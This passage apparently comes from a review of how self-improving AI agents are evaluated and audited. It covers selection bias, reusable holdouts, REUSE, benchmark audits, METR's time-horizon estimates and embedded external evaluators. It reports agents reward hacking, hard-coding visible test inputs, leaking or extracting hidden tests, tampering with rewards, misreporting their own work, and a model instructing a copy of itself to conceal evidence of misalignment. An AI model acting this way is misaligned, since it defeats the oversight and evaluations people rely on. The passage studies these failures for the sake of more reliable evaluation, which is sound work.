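The idealised loop of Chen and colleagues, which tries 99 changes that make no difference, shows what luck alone can do. All 100 versions, including the original, have the same true score, so their measured scores differ only by error. The first change has a one-in-two chance of beating the original. The second has a one-in-three chance of being the highest of the three scores so far, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

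1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The loop ends with the version that scored highest of the 100. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that highest score is on average 2.51σ above the true score. The original's score is right on average, so the loop reports an average gain of 2.51σ. For a system that passes half of 625 independent tasks, σ is 2 percentage points, so the loop would report an average gain of about 5 points without any real improvement. An unbiased audit on new tasks would show no gain on average.

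The false gain grows slowly as the search gets longer. With 1,000 useless changes, the loop accepts about 6.5 of them and reports a gain of about 6.5 points. Four times as many tasks would halve the false gain.

Real loops can do better or worse than this. Versions of the same agent usually pass and fail many of the same tasks, so their errors are similar and luck matters less. If the errors were identical, the loop would accept nothing. Developers can measure the effect of luck in their own system with a null control, which runs the same loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that cannot help. Only 17 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined reported one. Luck does seem to matter in practice. In a re-evaluation of 23 of the best candidates from one system, Athanor, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones.

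### Learning the answers from the scores

In the idealised loop, changes do not depend on earlier scores. Real agents use scores to decide what to try next, which can do more damage.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin tosses. An agent submits 400 sets of random answers and sees the score of each. The best set will score about 51.5%. The agent can score higher by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of all 400 sets on each question. Each set is now right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote scores about 56%, although the agent's expected score on new questions is still 50%.

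If someone had fixed 401 sets of answers in advance, there would be at least a 95% chance that every score was within 2.2 points of its true value. This guarantee does not cover the vote, because the agent built it from the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, observe that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. The error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number when the submissions are fixed in advance.

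Hiding the exact scores would not have prevented this. The agent only needed to know whether each set scored above or below 50%, which is one bit of information per submission.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 limit how much a holdout reveals. The first comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Developers can use a training set however they like, but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the program does the following:

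1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, for example within about one point, it returns the training score, which the developer already knew.
3. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout score with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also varies the threshold at random, so no single holdout task has much influence on its answers. An agent whose gains on the training tasks are real learns almost nothing about the holdout and can keep checking new candidates, while one that overfits the training tasks uses up the budget.

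The guarantee assumes that the holdout tasks are independent samples from the same source as future tasks. It can cover an enormous number of candidates if few of them overfit, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the answers for 1,000 candidates are all within five percentage points of the truth, while allowing for up to ten overfitted candidates. Dwork and colleagues' formula would require about 69 million holdout tasks, compared with about 2,100 if all the candidates were fixed in advance. The formula is very conservative, and far fewer tasks may be enough in practice. But a typical agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so its users cannot rely on this guarantee.

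The Ladder was designed for machine learning competitions, where participants submit many entries and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one point. If a new entry beats the participant's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it keeps showing the previous best. In the coin-toss example, after the first of the 400 random sets, only one or two would improve the displayed score, so the agent would learn almost nothing about which sets to reverse.

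The Ladder works because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by a full margin only a limited number of times, which keeps the history of answers short, but participants get no credit for small improvements. Blum and Hardt's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every entry, and halving the error takes about eight times as much data. With 10,000 test items and 1,000 entries, their formula guarantees the best score only to within about 16 percentage points, even with the best choice of margin.

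The simplest version of the Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several copies of an agent could create the same problem if each had its own record of best scores and they shared what they learned.

### REUSE: counting what the decisions reveal

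*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to self-improving agents. Its method, REUSE, uses one fixed set of evaluation tasks for the whole run and tells the agent only which candidate it promoted, if any. The sealed acceptance loop gave similarly brief answers, but REUSE also accounts for what the agent can learn from those answers.

In each round, the candidates and the current version attempt the same tasks. REUSE compares each candidate with the current version using only the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. On each of these tasks, a candidate that is no better than the current version has at most an even chance of being the one that succeeds. REUSE calculates the probability that such a candidate would win at least as many of these tasks as the tested candidate did. If this probability is below a limit, the tested candidate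 passes. REUSE then promotes the passing candidate with the largest gain.

The limit is what deals with reuse. The agent learns nothing about the evaluation tasks except the earlier decisions, so its next candidates can depend on those tasks only through the history of decisions. If there were *p* promotions in the first *t* − 1 rounds, with *K* candidates in each round, the number of possible histories is

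C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ,

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the rounds that had promotions. Any particular history determines the next candidates without reference to the evaluation tasks, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for it. REUSE divides the permitted risk α among all the candidates in all possible histories, which gives each comparison a risk of

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹].

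The risk of promoting any candidate that is not a real improvement is then at most α for the whole run. Part of each δ is used to calculate a lower bound on the total improvement, which people can inspect later but the agent does not see.

The limit becomes very strict over many rounds. With eight candidates per round and three earlier promotions, there are about 80 million possible histories by round 100. Suppose α is 5%, half of δ goes to the test, and two versions differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require the candidate to win 113 of the 200, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. REUSE would require 123 wins in the first round (2.3 points) and 157 in round 100 (5.7 points).

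Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that builds classifiers for types of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and they ran each acceptance rule 30 times. They called a promotion false if it brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. These are the results with 2,000 evaluation examples:

| Acceptance rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Real gain (points) | Overstatement of gain (points) |
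|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest scorer | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Divide 5% equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

About 20.7% of the population search's promotions were false, compared with none of REUSE's. Keeping the highest scorer still produced an equally good final system, so its false promotions apparently did little lasting harm. The main benefit of REUSE here is that people can trust each promotion. An ordinary test of each candidate also removed most false promotions, but it offers no guarantee for the whole run.

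REUSE reached its gain in about three promotions per run, so a few large improvements were available. An agent that improves in many small steps would probably do worse, because each step would have to pass the strict limit by itself. The only test so far is on this one classification task. The guarantee also requires that the evaluation tasks played no part in creating the original agent. This may not be true if the agent's language model was trained on a public benchmark.

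### Certificates that stay valid when tasks are added

Like Lu's rule, REUSE fixes the number of tasks in advance. An anytime-valid test does not need to, because its confidence interval holds at every sample size at once. A developer can check the results after each batch and stop at any point.

Sengupta builds such a gate for changes to an agent's scaffold:

1. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks under matching random conditions.
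2. The gate calculates a lower bound on the average gain.
3. It subtracts an allowance for how much the change might alter the data that the agent meets in use.
4. It accepts the change if the result is above zero, or below it by no more than a small tolerance. Otherwise, it keeps the old version.

Each decision leaves a certificate, a record of the outcome and of how much of the total error budget it used. The budget for the *k*th decision is

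δₖ = δ₀ / [3.39 × *k* × ln²(*k* + 1)].

These amounts add up to the total budget δ₀ however long the run lasts. If δ₀ is 5%, the first decision can use 3.1% and the tenth 0.026%. Being able to stop at any time also widens the interval. At the 5% level, Sengupta's formula makes it at least a fifth wider than the corresponding interval for a fixed number of tasks.

The guarantee may not hold inside a self-improvement loop, because the tests behind it assume that candidates do not depend on the data used to judge them. Sengupta leaves open whether it still holds when the agent designs its changes in response to earlier results. The allowance in the third step also requires a known limit on how strongly changes affect the data. Sengupta left this gate out of the live software-engineering experiments because it took too long to run, so those experiments provide no evidence of how often it would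 accept a bad change.

### Overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

Reusing a test set often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found this for ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs, and for Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting among the entries to one Kaggle competition. People usually submit serious attempts at the task, and few combine random guesses to exploit the leaderboard. The effect was also small in the forest-cover experiment, where the reused examples overstated a gain of about seven points by less than half a point.

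In all these cases, the reused tests resembled the tasks used to check the result. The gap can be much larger when the reused tests measure something different from what people want.

### Public and private scores of code agents

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from the ICLR 2026 conference, had agents improve programs by repeatedly editing them and checking a public score. A private evaluation then tested whether the gains were real. In 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the public score improved but the private one did not. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint their earlier study in full in *SpecBench*.

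The task in KernelBench is to write faster GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The public score measured the kernel's speed alone, and the private score measured how fast a whole model using it trained. ALE-Bench consists of problems such as scheduling and packing. Its public score used a few test cases, and its private score used the full set. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

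The problem worsened with more optimisation. On KernelBench, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This rise suggests that the agents made most of their real improvements early and later found more changes that helped only the public score. (The 73.8% is higher than both figures, so it was probably counted differently.)

The study counts all of these cases as reward hacking, but many may have more innocent explanations. A kernel can run faster on its own yet make no difference to training time, because most of that time is spent on other operations. The researchers also deliberately made the private evaluations more complex than the public ones. The KernelBench figure therefore includes both overfitting and cases where the public score measured the wrong thing. ALE-Bench is closer to pure overfitting, but it had only ten problems, and individual models' results varied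 widely between runs.

Asking the agents to review their own work did not reliably help. In one version, the agent looked for signs of reward hacking whenever its public score reached a new high. This lowered the share on KernelBench from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

The newer *SpecBench* has agents build 30 larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check combinations of features that the specification also requires. Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and more search did not eliminate the gap. The gap was smaller for stronger models and tended to be larger for longer programs. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the visible test inputs in a table. The agents could read the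 visible tests, so repeated use of the scores does not fully explain the gap.

Agents can game their scores less as they improve themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested a series of self-improved agents on 38 held-out pairs of kernels and training settings, and found less reward hacking in later agents than in earlier ones. The score that guided the agents' development did not measure reward hacking, and the study does not identify which changes reduced it.

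### New tasks graded by a judge with the same faults

An audit on new tasks removes the advantage of having fitted the old ones, but it can still mislead if its grader makes the same mistakes as the judge used in development. Chen and colleagues express this in a formula. Let *b* be the amount by which the development judge systematically overrates a system, and λ the share of this bias that the audit grader has too. If the audit has no other systematic error, then on average

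audited gain = true gain + λ × (rise in *b*).

Suppose the development judge gives long answers higher scores. The agent learns to write longer ones, which raises the judge's bias by 10 points while the real quality of its answers falls by 2. The development score rises by 8 points. If λ is 0.6, an audit on entirely new tasks will show a gain of 4 points, although the agent has become worse. Adding more tasks makes this estimate more precise, but it will still be 6 points too high.

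Using a different model as the grader does not make λ zero. In Zhou's self-judging experiment, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 26 percentage points for the model's own judge, 9 for the Llama judge (λ ≈ 0.35), 16 for Gemma (λ ≈ 0.6) and 20 for the larger Qwen model (λ ≈ 0.8). True accuracy hardly changed, but an audit by any of the other three judges would have shown an improvement.

MASS, one of the systems in Chen and colleagues' review, may have had the same problem. A single model did the tasks, evaluated the results and proposed improvements. Two outside models also judged the results, but one had written the synthetic tasks. The judges' scores rose, while results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. The benchmarks may have measured different skills from those the judges scored, so the difference in results does not prove the judges were wrong.

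Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as an executable test, a set of labelled answers or a panel of experts. Chen and colleagues advise using this reference on outputs produced after the optimisation, because a judge can do worse on those, as Zhou's did.

### How often studies use separate tests

To find out how researchers evaluate self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues searched for preprints that mentioned recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. Of the 173 they found, 114 reported experiments with a working improvement loop, and 90 of these described their own system as recursively self-improving. The team recorded 30 facts about each study, including how it chose its test tasks and how many times it ran the loop.

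By their count, 54 of the 90 studies (60%) tested the result on tasks that were not used to select changes, versions or settings. Another 14 used the test tasks for some selection, five kept only part of the main result separate, eight did not explain the separation, and nine had no test beyond the development tasks. Eleven studies reported the best version on the evaluation benchmark itself, which risks selecting lucky scores, as in the idealised loop. Fourteen systems also changed their own evaluators.

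The 60% is probably too high, because an AI assistant did the first reading of every paper. A person read a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. About 19% of the assistant's answers in the sample were therefore wrong. The assistant had credited 66% of the 29 sampled studies that stayed in the census with testing on unused tasks, but the final figure was 41%. Among the sampled studies that called their own system self-improving, the final figure was 45%, or 10 of 22. Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and had the assistant reread the affected items in all the papers, but nobody checked most of its answers for the papers outside the sample.

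The sample is small, so 10 of 22 is compatible with a true share of about 27% to 65%. But the assistant and people read the same papers, so chance in choosing the sample cannot explain why the assistant was too generous. The search also missed studies that call self-improvement by other names.

Repeated runs were rarer than separate tests. Researchers ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results in only 22% of the 90 studies, and in 14% of the human-checked sample. Cost is one likely reason, since a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. In 73% of the studies, the researchers reported a single run or did not state the number of runs, so readers cannot tell whether the loop would produce a similar gain in another run.

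## Human audit of runs and of the tests themselves

In the census by Chen and colleagues, human readers found that an AI assistant had given many studies too much credit. People can similarly check an agent's work by reading the records of its runs, and they can check the tests that scored those runs. A fixed automatic check applies the same rule to every candidate, so it can't reveal that the rule is wrong or that an agent satisfied it in a way nobody intended.

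### Benchmark tests that reject correct solutions

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

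The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the task description did not. One test file imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

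The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. Assuming the reviewers were right, the overall share is at least 16.4%, which is what it would be if the other 362 problems had no faults. Tests that o3 passed consistently probably don't reject all correct solutions, but they may accept wrong ones, and an audit of failures would not detect this.

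The audit also cast doubt on some successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly when the software's developers had added it. The release notes were probably in the model's training data. Automatic scoring counts this as an ordinary pass, but a person who reads the reasoning can see that it is weak evidence of programming skill.

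OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis.

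The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall. The largest disagreement was over tests too lenient to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers identified this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review identified it in 4.1%.

Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the deeper review, so both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed. Reviewing a random sample would help. If 100 sampled tasks included no broken ones, OpenAI could be about 95% confident that at most 3% of the 445, or 13 tasks, were broken.

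These counts also make the highest scores look suspicious. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but the engineers considered all but 482 tasks broken. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 of the tasks they considered broken, or at least 56 by the other review's count. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and knowledge of the original solutions others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

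Such faults do not by themselves explain why one version of an agent beats another, since both face the same tests. The Mendel Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench Pro could still be real. But a loop that selects agents for passing these tests may favour those that guess unstated requirements or stop at an incomplete fix.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates this from results on more than a hundred software tasks.

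In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

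| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

All three ways of handling attempts in which the model cheated have problems. Counting them as failures makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

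METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks are unreliable for values anywhere near 270 hours, and the amount of cheating may also depend on the wording of the prompts and instructions. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

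METR did not publish how it reviewed these runs, but its 2025 report on reward hacking describes the method it used then. METR picked out runs with unusually high scores and had a second language model look for suspicious behaviour. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people read the flagged runs. On tasks graded only as pass or fail, no score could be unusually high, so the choice of runs depended on the language model.

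METR compared the two methods on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases of cheating, the language model found two more, and the score rule found one more. If their errors were independent, the standard estimate from this overlap would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases in total, one more than the two methods found together. With such small counts, this is at best a rough guide, and both methods may well have missed subtle cheating. The 11.3-hour figure is uncertain for the same reason, because any successful cheating that METR missed in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs counted as a real success.

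### A robot that passed its tests but not its task

The robot that learned to stop exactly on the edge of its evaluator's sphere comes from *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), in which coding agents rewrote a simulated kitchen robot's software for 123 rounds. The target task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. They could change the robot's skills and add outside models for vision or planning, but only people could change the harness, including the evaluators and acceptance tests.

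The harness accepted 57 changes after its replays and paired trials, but the robot failed all 486 completed attempts at the fridge task and all 256 at a simpler cabinet task. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts to put an object in the sink, though nine of those 14 runs had failed at intermediate steps. In most of the successes, the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall into the sink.

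Part of the explanation is that a long task multiplies the chances of failure. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that step *i* succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. The whole task succeeds with probability *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₘ, and improving step *j* by Δ*p*ⱼ raises this by

(*p*₁…*p*ⱼ₋₁) × Δ*p*ⱼ × (*p*ⱼ₊₁…*p*ₘ).

If each of 15 steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds 3.5% of the time, and raising one step to 90% increases this only to 4.0%. Early failures also limit the evidence about later steps. Once all three tasks were running, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step and fewer than 3% got through the first four. In one round, five of the six new test cases for a grasping change never reached the grasp. The loop therefore kept working on the beginning of the task, and 51 of the 57 accepted changes were to perception.

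The evaluators and tests also had faults. The reach evaluator counted a position as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the arm's base. The robot parked between 0.849 and 0.850 metres away 276 times, and the arm could not reach far enough in the grasps that followed. Raising the robot's torso would have made the top shelf reachable, but the description of its controls did not mention this. Wang also found that the gate had accepted 22 changes in rounds 40 to 65 that neither won nor lost any comparisons in new scenes. When the harness repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had given different results, 16 of the differences did not recur.

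People made 113 repairs to the harness during the run, about two for every accepted change. Some made a clear difference. An early evaluator misdiagnosed failures when the condiments were out of view. After people corrected it, an agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a bug in it and used it to make the robot look around. Another repair dealt with requests for new models that the harness had recorded as failed attempts. An agent had read those records and decided not to repeat a request because it seemed to be on file already.

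People also introduced problems. After they added a warning about repairs that worked only in particular scenes, the agents declined all eight problems in two rounds. After a later change to one paragraph of the instructions, the agents made edits in 11 of 12 attempts.

The count of successes on the target task showed that the robot had failed, without any human judgement. People helped by finding out why the tests kept passing. The agents also helped, because when one refused to change a skill and explained why, it was often describing a real fault in the harness. Only people could repair these faults. Each repair also changed the check, so edits accepted in different rounds did not all meet the same standard.

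This was a single run in one simulated kitchen, with no control runs, and both the agents' models and the tasks changed during it. Wang acknowledges that the records can show likely causes but not how much each mattered. A different agent or more computation might have solved the task. Still, the agents had no control over the harness, and its approval of 57 changes was poor evidence that the robot was getting closer to its goal.

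### The cost and accuracy of human review

Human audits require a lot of labour. The SWE-bench Pro audit, with five engineers per task, needed 1,430 separate reviews, and the SWE-bench Verified audit needed at least 828. In a collection of 10,919 agent runs described by METR (2025), people had reviewed 2,690, or about a quarter. Longer tasks may make auditing harder. In a January note on time horizons, METR (2026) expects agents that need fewer interventions to fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

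Whether full checking is worthwhile depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI reviewer in which looking up one line of a draft counts as 3 minutes and a missed error counts as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which illustrates how much a partial check can miss. Each figure comes from 25 defective drafts, and human reviewers might do better or worse.

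Reading a random sample of runs is a poor way to find rare behaviour. Denison and colleagues trained a model that tampered with its reward in about one trial in 730. Someone reading 100 random trials would have a 13% chance of seeing a case, and would need to read about 2,200 for a 95% chance. Selecting suspicious runs finds more cases for the same effort, but the sample can then no longer be used to estimate how common they are.

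Several experts can also approve a faulty test. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. The 82 faulty problems were among the 500 that remained. The first reviewers may have missed the faults or applied a looser standard than the later reviewers.

A formal proof can remove the need to review some details, but someone still has to check what it proves. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes 12 pairs of small code packages, one clean and one deliberately defective in each pair. All 24 passed formal verification. An expert confirmed the defects in about five minutes per pair, but already knew which versions were defective, so finding unknown defects could take much longer.

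AI reviewers could reduce the work of human auditors, but they often notice different things. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers examined 446 proposed changes to instruction files for coding agents. They found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and experts had confirmed as valid. In ordinary use, 19.0% of AI comments were about formatting, compared with 2.8% of human comments, while people commented far more often on missing content. The detection rates count only concerns that humans had raised, so they do not measure how many valid problems only the AI found.

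AI can find problems that people would not look for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some praised the AI for examining code that a human reviewer would not have opened. But one of the scientists who thought the AI was right had not read all of the code, and another used Claude Code to check the AI's criticism. In such cases, a human verdict may add little independent evidence to the AI's verdict.

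AI assistance seems to work better when reviewers can trace its answers to a source. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that supplied citations to people reviewing requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against a party who has not responded. With the assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, but their confidence did not rise significantly. The result may not extend to audits of agents, because default judgments have stated legal requirements and many judgments about an agent's work have no stated requirements to check against.

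### When the agent writes the record

Reviewers often have to rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined statements that coding agents made while developing software. About 23% of Claude's responses and 22% of Codex's contained at least one inaccuracy. Explanations of how the code worked or why it failed were wrong about 10% of the time. AI made these assessments and agreed with people on 93% to 98% of the items compared, depending on the type of statement. A reviewer who accepted the agents' explanations would therefore make mistakes even if the agents were not trying to mislead anyone.

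An agent can also make the record less informative, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent stopped writing the markers that a detector relied on. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected such open misbehaviour. It would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a normal test before release could not establish whether they had, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

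A similar problem arises when a company uses its models to measure its own progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. The rise may be accurate, but the models could also have overstated how much of the work Claude led. Outside reviewers could check by rating a sample of the same work.

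### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough, because a dangerous model may cause harm inside the company long before its release, and because many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

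Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) commits METR to publishing the results of its risk assessments and requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. However, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

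OpenAI's arrangements began with a dispute over its dismissal of three employees in October. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied this.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations:

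- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, as *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, connected with OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
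- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this as an independent assessment of the tests' scope and quality, so it resembles the audits of the coding benchmarks.

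Critics consider this much less than OpenAI promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the program does not meet the September promise.

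An evaluator that is independent of a model can still depend on the company that built the model. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The new agreement with Apollo Research allows Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what its team could not examine.
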